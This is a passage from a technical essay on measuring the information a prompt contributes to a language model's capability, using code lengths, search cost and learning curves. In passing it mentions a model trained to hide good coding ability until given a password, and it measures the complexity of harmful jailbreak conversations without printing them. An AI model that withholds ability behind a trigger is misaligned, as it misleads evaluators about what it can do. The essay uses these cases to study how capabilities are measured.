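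Pass replies that the measure is working as intended, because it prices whatever target the evaluator declares. The remedy is to declare a better one. If a program can check proofs, the target can be the verdict "accepted" instead of the text of any particular proof. A valid proof has to appear before the model stops reasoning, and the checker then gives its verdict. The code length of "accepted" is zero after a valid proof and infinite otherwise, so the value depends only on cost:

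$$\text{value} = \log_2 \frac{\text{median cost of an accepted proof without the prompt}}{\text{median cost with the prompt}}.$$

If the medians are 40,000 and 5,000 tokens, the prompt is worth 3 bits. Random comments don't help, because the checker ignores them and they take tokens to write. For essays or designs, which have no checker, Pass suggests having a model rewrite the target in different words, in the hope that this will remove padding. He leaves developing and testing this idea to future work.

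Verified targets have a drawback for hard tasks because a run that never finds a proof has infinite cost. If more than half of the runs fail, the median cost is infinite too. A prompt that raises the success rate from 10% to 40% has no defined value at the median, because the median cost is infinite with and without it. An evaluator can use a lower percentile, but a prompt that makes a task possible for the first time has no finite value at any percentile.

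When the target is a fixed text, a very short prompt can have a large value. Pass points out that a single token can raise the log-probability of a long output by hundreds of bits. One example is a model trained to write good code only after a password. If the password lowers the code length of a program from 400 bits to 10, its value is 390 bits, although a one-token password takes only about 17 bits to write down.

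Under ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, being given a prompt can't shorten the program for $z$ by much more than the prompt's own length, because the program could include the prompt itself. Pass's programs can't add a prompt to the input, since they only determine the model's random choices. The value therefore measures the prompt's effect, which can be far larger than the information it supplied. The 390 bits of code were in the model and the password only brought them out, so anyone dividing the credit between a model and its elicitor has to distinguish the prompt's effect from the information it supplied.

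A misleading prompt has a negative value. If a false hint lowers the probability of the right answer from 1/2 to 1/64, its value is −5 bits. A program in ordinary conditional complexity can ignore its input, but a language model may be unable to ignore what it has read. The negative value correctly reflects this effect and doesn't mean that the model lacks five bits of knowledge.

### The cost of a search with restarts

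The token-cost theorem assumes that the reasoning stays fixed while the model samples new answers. In practice, one would start again if the reasoning went wrong. Suppose that without a prompt, 40% of runs reach the right answer after 1,000 tokens, while the other 60% go wrong and leave a probability of only $2^{-30}$ of sampling it. With the prompt, 60% succeed. The median number of tokens needed falls from about $10^{12}$ to 1,000, so the prompt is worth 30 bits. But someone who can recognise a right answer and restart needs on average about 2,500 tokens without the prompt and 1,667 with it, a reduction of only 0.58 bits.

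Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, measure the cost of a search that allows restarts. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a run finds a verified answer within $t$ steps. If every run stops after $t$ steps, the search needs $1/F(t)$ runs on average, and the best cutoff gives the search cost:

$$\tau^* = \min_t \frac{t}{F(t)}.$$

Suppose 1% of runs succeed within 100 tokens and 50% within 20,000. Repeated short runs use 10,000 tokens on average to reach a success, and repeated long runs use 40,000, so the short runs are better. We don't need to know the best cutoff in advance, because a standard schedule that mixes short and long runs comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest average token use.

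Dividing time by probability also prevents lucky guesses from counting as skill. To find a 20-bit password, one program tries all $2^{20}$ possibilities. Another guesses the first 8 bits and tries all $2^{12}$ possibilities for the rest. When the second program succeeds, it takes only 4,096 steps, but it succeeds once in 256 runs, so its time divided by its probability is 4,096 × 256, which is again $2^{20}$. Average running time would be a worse measure because any chance of a run that never ends makes it infinite.

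A prompt's value could then be the logarithm of the ratio of the search time without it to the search time with it. Achille and Soatto calculate that ten bits of prompt, all relevant to the solution, can make the search about 1,000 times faster. They also prove that the search time to reach a solution through an intermediate state is at most the search time to reach that state multiplied by the search time from there to the solution. This limits the value of triggers, because the intermediate state can be one in which the model has written the trigger itself. Putting the trigger in the prompt then can't speed up the search by a factor greater than the search time the model would need to find the trigger. A token that the model writes at the start of its reasoning once in $2^{17}$ runs is therefore worth at most about 17 bits, provided that it works as well there as in the prompt.

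Pass acknowledges that Achille and Soatto's measure of search effort is a natural one and shows how it relates to his own. For verified targets, one can replace the median in Pass's measure with any percentile, add a penalty for how rare runs that good are, and choose the percentile that minimizes the total. The result is the logarithm of Achille and Soatto's measure.

He objects that the number of tokens needed can depend on runs too rare to observe. Suppose one run in a billion succeeds after 10 tokens and all the others need $10^{12}$. Restarting after every 10 tokens until a run succeeds would take $10^{10}$ tokens on average, a hundred times fewer than a single long run. An evaluator who samples 64 runs will almost certainly see only long ones and overestimate the number of tokens needed by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits. Finding the rare success may take billions of samples, whereas a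 few hundred are enough to estimate the median fairly well.

The objection is about what an evaluator can measure, so it doesn't show that the median is the better quantity. For tasks with a checker, search cost seems closer to what people want to know, since someone who can recognise success will keep trying. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because an attacker can run a model thousands of times and needs only one success. Pass proposes a compromise that uses a fixed set of percentiles, such as the best half, quarter and eighth of runs, and adds the penalty for rarity. A modest sample is enough to estimate this measure, but the measure can still differ from the true search cost by any amount.

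### The same model on both sides

Using the model as its own reference machine makes prompt value much easier to measure than conditional Kolmogorov complexity. The evaluator scores a given prompt and a given target, so there is no need to find the shortest prompt or program. Earlier measures had the problem of subtracting one upper bound from another, but here sampling can estimate both terms. With verified targets, the evaluator doesn't need the model's probabilities and only has to run the model, check the results and measure the compute used.

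The drawback is that the baseline already includes everything the model knows. Suppose a strong model needs 2,000 tokens to prove a theorem without a hint and 1,000 with it, while a weak model needs 1,024,000 without the hint and 1,000 with it. The hint is worth 1 bit to the strong model and 10 bits to the weak one. The measure gives the strong model no credit for the knowledge that made the hint less useful to it. A value near zero can mean either that the model already knew how to do the task or that it couldn't do the task and the hint didn't help.

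Reporting the two medians separately shows that the weak model has much more difficulty without help. The medians are about 11 and 10 bits for the strong model and 20 and 10 bits for the weak one. But the strong model's lower figure without help could come from good reasoning or from having seen the proof in training. Pass's GSM8K problems have the same ambiguity because they came from the dataset's public training portion, which the model may have seen.

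Hernández-Orallo also counts running time but uses one fixed reference model to set the difficulty of each item for every model tested. Across twelve models, difficulty and performance had a rank correlation of −0.79, so items that were difficult for a reference model with 14 billion weights also tended to be hard for the others. A shared scale like this can be used to compare models, which prompt value alone can't, but the number of bits then depends on what the chosen reference model has learned.

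## Whether every count assumes an answer about prior knowledge

Pass's measure is conditional on whatever information the model already has, and Hernández-Orallo's on what one reference model has learned. Other measures depend on similar assumptions. A short argument from coding theory shows that counting an extra input in bits requires treating something as already known, and that the choice of what that is affects how much credit the model gets.

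### From lengths to probabilities

A prompt has a length in bits only after someone has chosen a code. Suppose Alice and Bob encode each prompt at eight bits per character, followed by an eight-bit end marker. "Show your working" then takes 144 bits. If they instead agree that a single 0 stands for "Show your working" and add a 1 to the start of every other prompt, "Show your working" takes 1 bit and every other prompt takes one bit more than before.

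As in the horse race, Kraft's inequality limits how many codewords can be short. When no codeword is the beginning of another, the terms $2^{-L(x)}$ add up to at most 1, where $L(x)$ is the length of the codeword for $x$. Bédard proves this by giving each codeword of $L$ bits a piece of the interval from 0 to 1 with width $2^{-L}$. For example, the codeword 10 gets the numbers whose binary digits start with 0.10, which run from 0.5 to 0.75. Two pieces overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, so none of these pieces overlap and their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can build such a code by assigning pieces from left to right, widest first. The inequality also holds for every other code that allows only one reading of each message.

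The numbers $P(x) = 2^{-L(x)}$ therefore behave like probabilities, and if they sum to less than 1, the remainder is left for inputs that have no codeword. In Alice and Bob's code, "Show your working" has a probability of 1/2, as if half of all elicitors used it. The code length, $-\log_2 P(x)$, measures how surprising $x$ is to someone whose starting probabilities, called a prior, are $P$.

Even counts that look neutral contain a prior. Counting 17 bits for every token gives all 131,072 tokens the same probability at every position, so a fluent instruction is no more likely than a random jumble of the same length. Counting 208 bits for an adapter of 13 numbers makes every setting of those numbers equally likely and rules out adapters of any other shape. A program file has no end marker, but including one adds only about 27 bits to the 4,358-bit program that adapted Olmo3-32B. Sterkenburg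 (2026) points out more generally in *Solomonoff Induction* that "compressible" is relative to a way of measuring length, just as "probable" is relative to a distribution.

Suppose we measure the elicitor's share of a success by the number of bits in the extra input. The share is small if the input was likely under the prior and large if it was unlikely, even though the model, the input and the score are the same in both cases. In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) illustrates how the amount a teacher has to supply depends on what the pupil has already experienced. An English speaker can learn the Chinese word for "horse" from one line in a dictionary, but someone from a culture without horses needs a description of the animal's anatomy and how it differs from other animals.

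A file's size doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so a program can be 4,358 bits long even if nobody holds the prior that its code implies. The prior matters when someone infers from the small file that the model was missing little information. That inference works only if nobody designed the code to make this particular file short.

Some measures count something other than the bits of an input. Hernandez and colleagues count characters of training data, to which Kraft's inequality doesn't apply. But the network they train from scratch serves as a prior, because the amount of data it needs depends on what its designers built into it. Achille and Soatto count search time, whose logarithm includes the code length of a successful attempt under the distribution that generates the attempts.

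### What each proposal takes as given

| Proposal | Reference machine or learner | Baseline | What is free | Search charged? | Computing time charged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Python, with the model compressing prompts and data | None measured | Weights, tokenizer, Python libraries | No | No |
| Perez and colleagues | Best of ten learners, most of them pre-trained | Same learners without the added ability | Learners, inputs, the added ability | No | No |
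| Hernandez and colleagues | Untrained network of the same size | That network trained only on the new task | Pre-training data, architecture, tokenizer | No | No |
| Donoway and colleagues | The model as it trains | Its final loss | Starting weights, questions, training algorithm | No | No |
| Cosma | The model | None | Model, chat template | No | No |
| Burden and colleagues | A user, with LLaMA-2 as stand-in | None | The model's replies, LLaMA-2's training | No | No |
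| Hernández-Orallo | One fixed model | None | That model's training | No | Yes |
| Pass | The model | Same model without the prompt | The prompt, the content of the reasoning | For the answer, not for the prompt | Yes |
| Achille and Soatto | The model | Same model without the prompt | The prompt, the answer checker | For the answer, not for the prompt | Yes |

Every row has something in the "free" column, and no proposal counts the work of finding the extra input. Leaving out that work can hide a large part of the input, because a search procedure is also a way of encoding what it finds. Suppose a script has a public language model propose prompts from a fixed random seed, and the first one that works is number 1,000,000. Anyone with the script can recover the prompt from that number, which takes 20 bits to write down. Writing out the prompt itself, if it has 500 tokens, takes 8,500 bits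 at 17 bits per token. The difference comes from treating the public model, the script and a million steps of computation as free.

### Invariance and short inputs

The lengths of a string's shortest programs on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, so defenders of Kolmogorov complexity can argue that the choice of machine matters little. Sterkenburg distinguishes two uses of this result. If we fix the two machines and then consider longer and longer strings, the complexity per symbol on one machine approaches that on the other, but if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference can be any size. Measuring a capability is like the second case, because the model and the task already exist when the evaluator picks a reference.

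The same limitation appears when we compare priors directly. A learner that averages the predictions of many predictors, each with its own starting weight, needs at most $-\log_2 w$ bits more on any data than a predictor whose weight is $w$. If a predictor that predicts arithmetic well has a weight of only $2^{-4000}$, the learner may need up to 4,000 bits more than that predictor. This difference can be negligible for a large dataset, but for an extra input of a few thousand bits, it could be the entire measurement.

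The invariance theorem also doesn't cover code lengths under the predictors researchers use in practice, such as LLaMA-2, because it applies only to shortest programs on universal machines. Sterkenburg describes a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth raised about Solomonoff prediction, a method that gives more weight to patterns with short programs. Defenders of the method answer the objection that it is incomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by pointing to long-run convergence. They can't use both answers together, because two computable approximations may never converge.

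An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows that the code lengths of two computable predictors can differ by more than any constant. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A program that contains the predictor can generate this sequence, yet the predictor needs at least one bit to encode every item. A second predictor that contains the first and always gives high probability to the opposite bit needs almost no bits. Their code lengths differ by about a million bits after a million items, and by about two million after two million.

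The same construction works with a language model. In a text where every token is the one GPT-2 ranks least likely, each token has a probability of at most 1 in 50,257 and takes at least 15.6 bits to encode. A predictor that runs GPT-2 and assigns nearly all the probability to the token GPT-2 ranks last could encode the text in almost no bits. People don't write prompts like this, so the differences that matter in practice are probably much smaller. But the theorem doesn't limit them, so evaluators have to measure them.

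### Natural machines and circular arguments

If some machine were uniquely natural, evaluators could use it and ignore the others. Earlier attempts to find one ran into relabellings and circular definitions. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, gives a further reason to doubt that such a search can avoid assumptions about prior knowledge. Ray Solomonoff's predictor feeds random bits to a universal machine and uses the probability that the output starts with a given string. One can also build a predictor by listing all the data-generating processes that a program can at least approximate, giving each a weight, and averaging their predictions. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that the two methods produce the same set of predictors, provided that a program can also approximate the weights. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior, so anyone who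 argues that a machine is natural must also show that the corresponding prior is natural.

Solomonoff himself changed his mind about this. For a long time, he considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective one. He later accepted the choice as an unavoidable, subjective way to supply prior information. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made a similar move when he replaced a single rule for learning from experience with a family of rules. For a yes/no event that has happened $k$ times in $n$ trials, these rules give "yes" on the next trial a probability of

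$$\frac{k + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how slowly the learner responds to evidence. After eight "yes" results in a row, the probability is 90% with $\lambda = 2$ but only about 54% with $\lambda = 100$. The number of examples a from-scratch baseline needs depends on the same kind of choice.

A defender could try to justify a preference for simplicity by its results. Solomonoff's predictors give more probability to strings with short programs, and their predictions have been proved to converge almost certainly to the true probabilities if the data come from a computable process. This seems to show that favouring simplicity leads to the truth, as Occam's razor suggests. If it did, there would be a special reason to measure what a model lacks by the length of the shortest program.

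Sterkenburg shows that the argument is circular. Because the two constructions produce the same predictors, "favours simplicity" here means "assumes that the data come from a computable process". The proof then shows that predictors making this assumption are reliable when it is true. Any predictor that averages over a list of possible processes has the same guarantee for the processes on its list, whether or not they are simple. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, similarly calls the textbook defences of Occam's razor "wishful, circular, or irrelevant".

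Rathmanner and Hutter defend Solomonoff's prior as universal because it can handle any inference problem, much as the axioms of set theory can express all of mathematics. But a prior can cover every possibility and still give some of them unreasonably small weights. The proof that the prior is reliable applies equally to all universal machines, including one with a test's answer key built in, so it can't help an evaluator decide which machine gives a fair bit count for a prompt.

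Describing a language model's code lengths as approximations to Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help either. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's method for some universal machine and some limit on computation. By this standard zlib, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 all qualify, even though zlib ranked two of Burden and colleagues' conversations in the opposite order from the two language models.

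Still, measuring a capability is less circular than the argument for Occam's razor. An evaluator who uses a predictor trained on English assumes that English instructions take few bits to encode, but that assumption doesn't determine whether a given instruction will work on one model and fail on another, so the evaluator has to test that. The coin-flip test needs only the even weaker assumption that the machine was chosen before the flips. On any such machine, a 50-bit prompt can supply only a small part of the 714 bits needed to pass.

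### Letting the question choose the reference

One can also accept that a count assumes some prior knowledge and choose the assumption to suit the question. Sterkenburg similarly advises machine-learning researchers to think hard about which bias their learning method has or should have, since every usable method has some bias.

Suppose a prompt contains ordinary instructions and the names of several specialist techniques. A predictor of general English might encode it in 160 bits, while a predictor of the specialist literature might need only 60. A developer who has the prompt in a file of 1,000 needs ten bits to pick it out. The model itself, when asked to suggest prompts, might write it once in 4,096 attempts, which corresponds to 12 bits. These invented figures are compatible because each measures how much information a different person or procedure would have to add. A report that gives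 the figure of 160 bits should therefore specify that it applies to someone with general knowledge of English.

An evaluator can sometimes measure the prior directly, without using a language model to stand in for novices. If five out of 100 novices write a working prompt at the first attempt, the probability of success is about 5%, or 4.3 bits. This method counts all the wordings that work, whereas the code length of a single prompt counts only one. The difference can be large. Under LLaMA-2, the least complex of the clearly harmful conversations that Burden and colleagues studied took 43.7 bits, so its exact wording should come up about once in 14 trillion attempts. Somebody still wrote it, presumably because many other wordings would have worked as well.

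The direct method works only for easy tasks. With 100 participants, the smallest success rate above zero is 1%, which corresponds to a difficulty of 6.6 bits. Measuring a difficulty of 40 bits would take about a trillion attempts. For harder tasks, evaluators still need a predictor, but they can check its predictions against people's results on easier tasks.

The choice of question can change a result by several orders of magnitude. For GSM8K, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reported about $5 \times 10^6$ bits for the pre-trained Olmo3-7B and $10^4$ for the post-trained one, with training data included in the count. Suppose we want to know what an outsider would have to add after the developer publishes the pre-trained weights. The outsider can download MetaMath, a public dataset, so it makes little sense to count its contents.

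A program could download the dataset by name, train an adapter and answer the questions. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the script for training on data takes 2,832 bits and the one for using an adapter takes 8,376. A 30-character dataset name adds 240. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the total is about 11,400 bits, almost as low as the figure for the post-trained model. The five million bits instead measure how much information the pre-trained model would need from someone who couldn't download anything.

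Stating the question rules out many reference learners but rarely leaves just one, because novices differ in their languages and education, and outsiders differ in what they can download. An evaluator can test how much the result varies among those that remain.

### When a ranking survives a change of reference

Instead of choosing one reference, an evaluator can try several and report only the rankings that hold under all of them. A simple condition guarantees this in advance. Suppose one model needs $a$ bits for a task and another needs $b$, with $a < b$, and changing the reference can move each length by at most $c$. In the worst case, the smaller length rises by $c$ and the larger one falls by $c$. For the new lengths $a'$ and $b'$,

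$$b' - a' \ge (b-c) - (a+c) = (b-a) - 2c.$$

Changing the reference therefore cannot reverse the ranking if the gap $b-a$ is more than $2c$. If the gap is smaller, the ranking may reverse, but not necessarily, since both lengths may change by similar amounts.

Gaps of a few hundred bits are usually too small to pass this test. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, and if $c$ is 300, a ranking needs a gap of more than 600 bits. Moving script code into a Python library can change a total by thousands of bits. If $c$ is 3,000, a ranking needs a gap of more than 6,000 bits, which is larger than the whole 4,358-bit program for Olmo3-32B.

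The conversations that Burden and colleagues measured provide a test of the condition. Conversation B is 280 bits smaller than C under zlib. Switching to GPT-2 lowers B by 20 bits and C by 305, so $c$ is 305. The gap is less than $2c$, or 610 bits, so the condition gives no guarantee, and the ranking reverses. Conversation A is 251 bits larger than C under GPT-2. Switching to GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 changes neither length by more than 41 bits, so the condition guarantees that A stays larger than C under all three predictors.

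Gaps of several orders of magnitude can survive much larger changes. Olmo3-7B's figure is five million bits before post-training and ten thousand after it, and that ranking holds as long as $c$ is less than about 2.5 million bits, or 312 kilobytes. If translating between two programming languages takes an interpreter of 100 kilobytes, the ranking is the same for both. It isn't guaranteed if one reference counts the bits in public datasets and the other doesn't, since that change alone can remove nearly five million bits from the larger figure.

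A large gap also gives no protection against a poor search, because the measured lengths are only upper bounds.

Someone also has to decide which references to try. If the list includes every universal machine, no ranking will hold under all of them, because some machine has a solution for the lower-ranked model built in. If it contains only predictors trained on similar English text, their agreement is weak evidence for a ranking. Choosing a range of reasonable references assumes less about prior knowledge than choosing one, but it still assumes something. References in a broad range will disagree about many pairs of models, and those pairs should be reported as undecided.

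### The shape of the learning curve

The last reply is to ignore the total number of bits and look at how it changes with more examples. If two references differed only by a fixed number of bits, their curves would have the same shape. The shape of excess description length (EDL) per example might then distinguish elicitation from teaching without any assumption about prior knowledge.

A simple learner shows why this doesn't work in general. It considers two possibilities: either the yes/no labels follow a particular rule, or they are coin flips. It starts by giving the rule a weight of $w$. Suppose all the labels do follow the rule. After $n$ labels, the total code length is

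$$-\log_2\left(w + (1-w)\,2^{-n}\right),$$

which rises towards $-\log_2 w$. A learner with $w = 1/2$ needs just under one bit in total. A learner with $w = 2^{-20}$ needs about 20, because it keeps treating the labels as coin flips until some 20 of them have matched the rule.

The table shows the EDL per example for the two learners.

| Examples | $w = 1/2$ | $w = 2^{-20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
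| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The first column falls throughout, which is the proposed sign of elicitation, while the second rises and then falls, which is the proposed sign of teaching. The two learners have the same labels and rule and differ only in starting weight, so the shape also depends on the prior.

An evaluator wants this when the learner is the model being tested, because the starting weight represents the model's own prior. EDL therefore needs no outside predictor to supply one. But in real training, the shape also depends on the training settings and the choice of questions. The order of the examples affects the total too, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* recommends using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

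*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses the area between the learning curve and its final level as the length of the trained network. For the simple learner, this area is close to $-\log_2 w$, so it measures how far the learner's starting expectations were from the rule. Once both learners have found the rule, they need almost no bits for new labels, and their curves become nearly identical. The late part of the curve hardly depends on the prior, so it can't show what either learner knew at the start.
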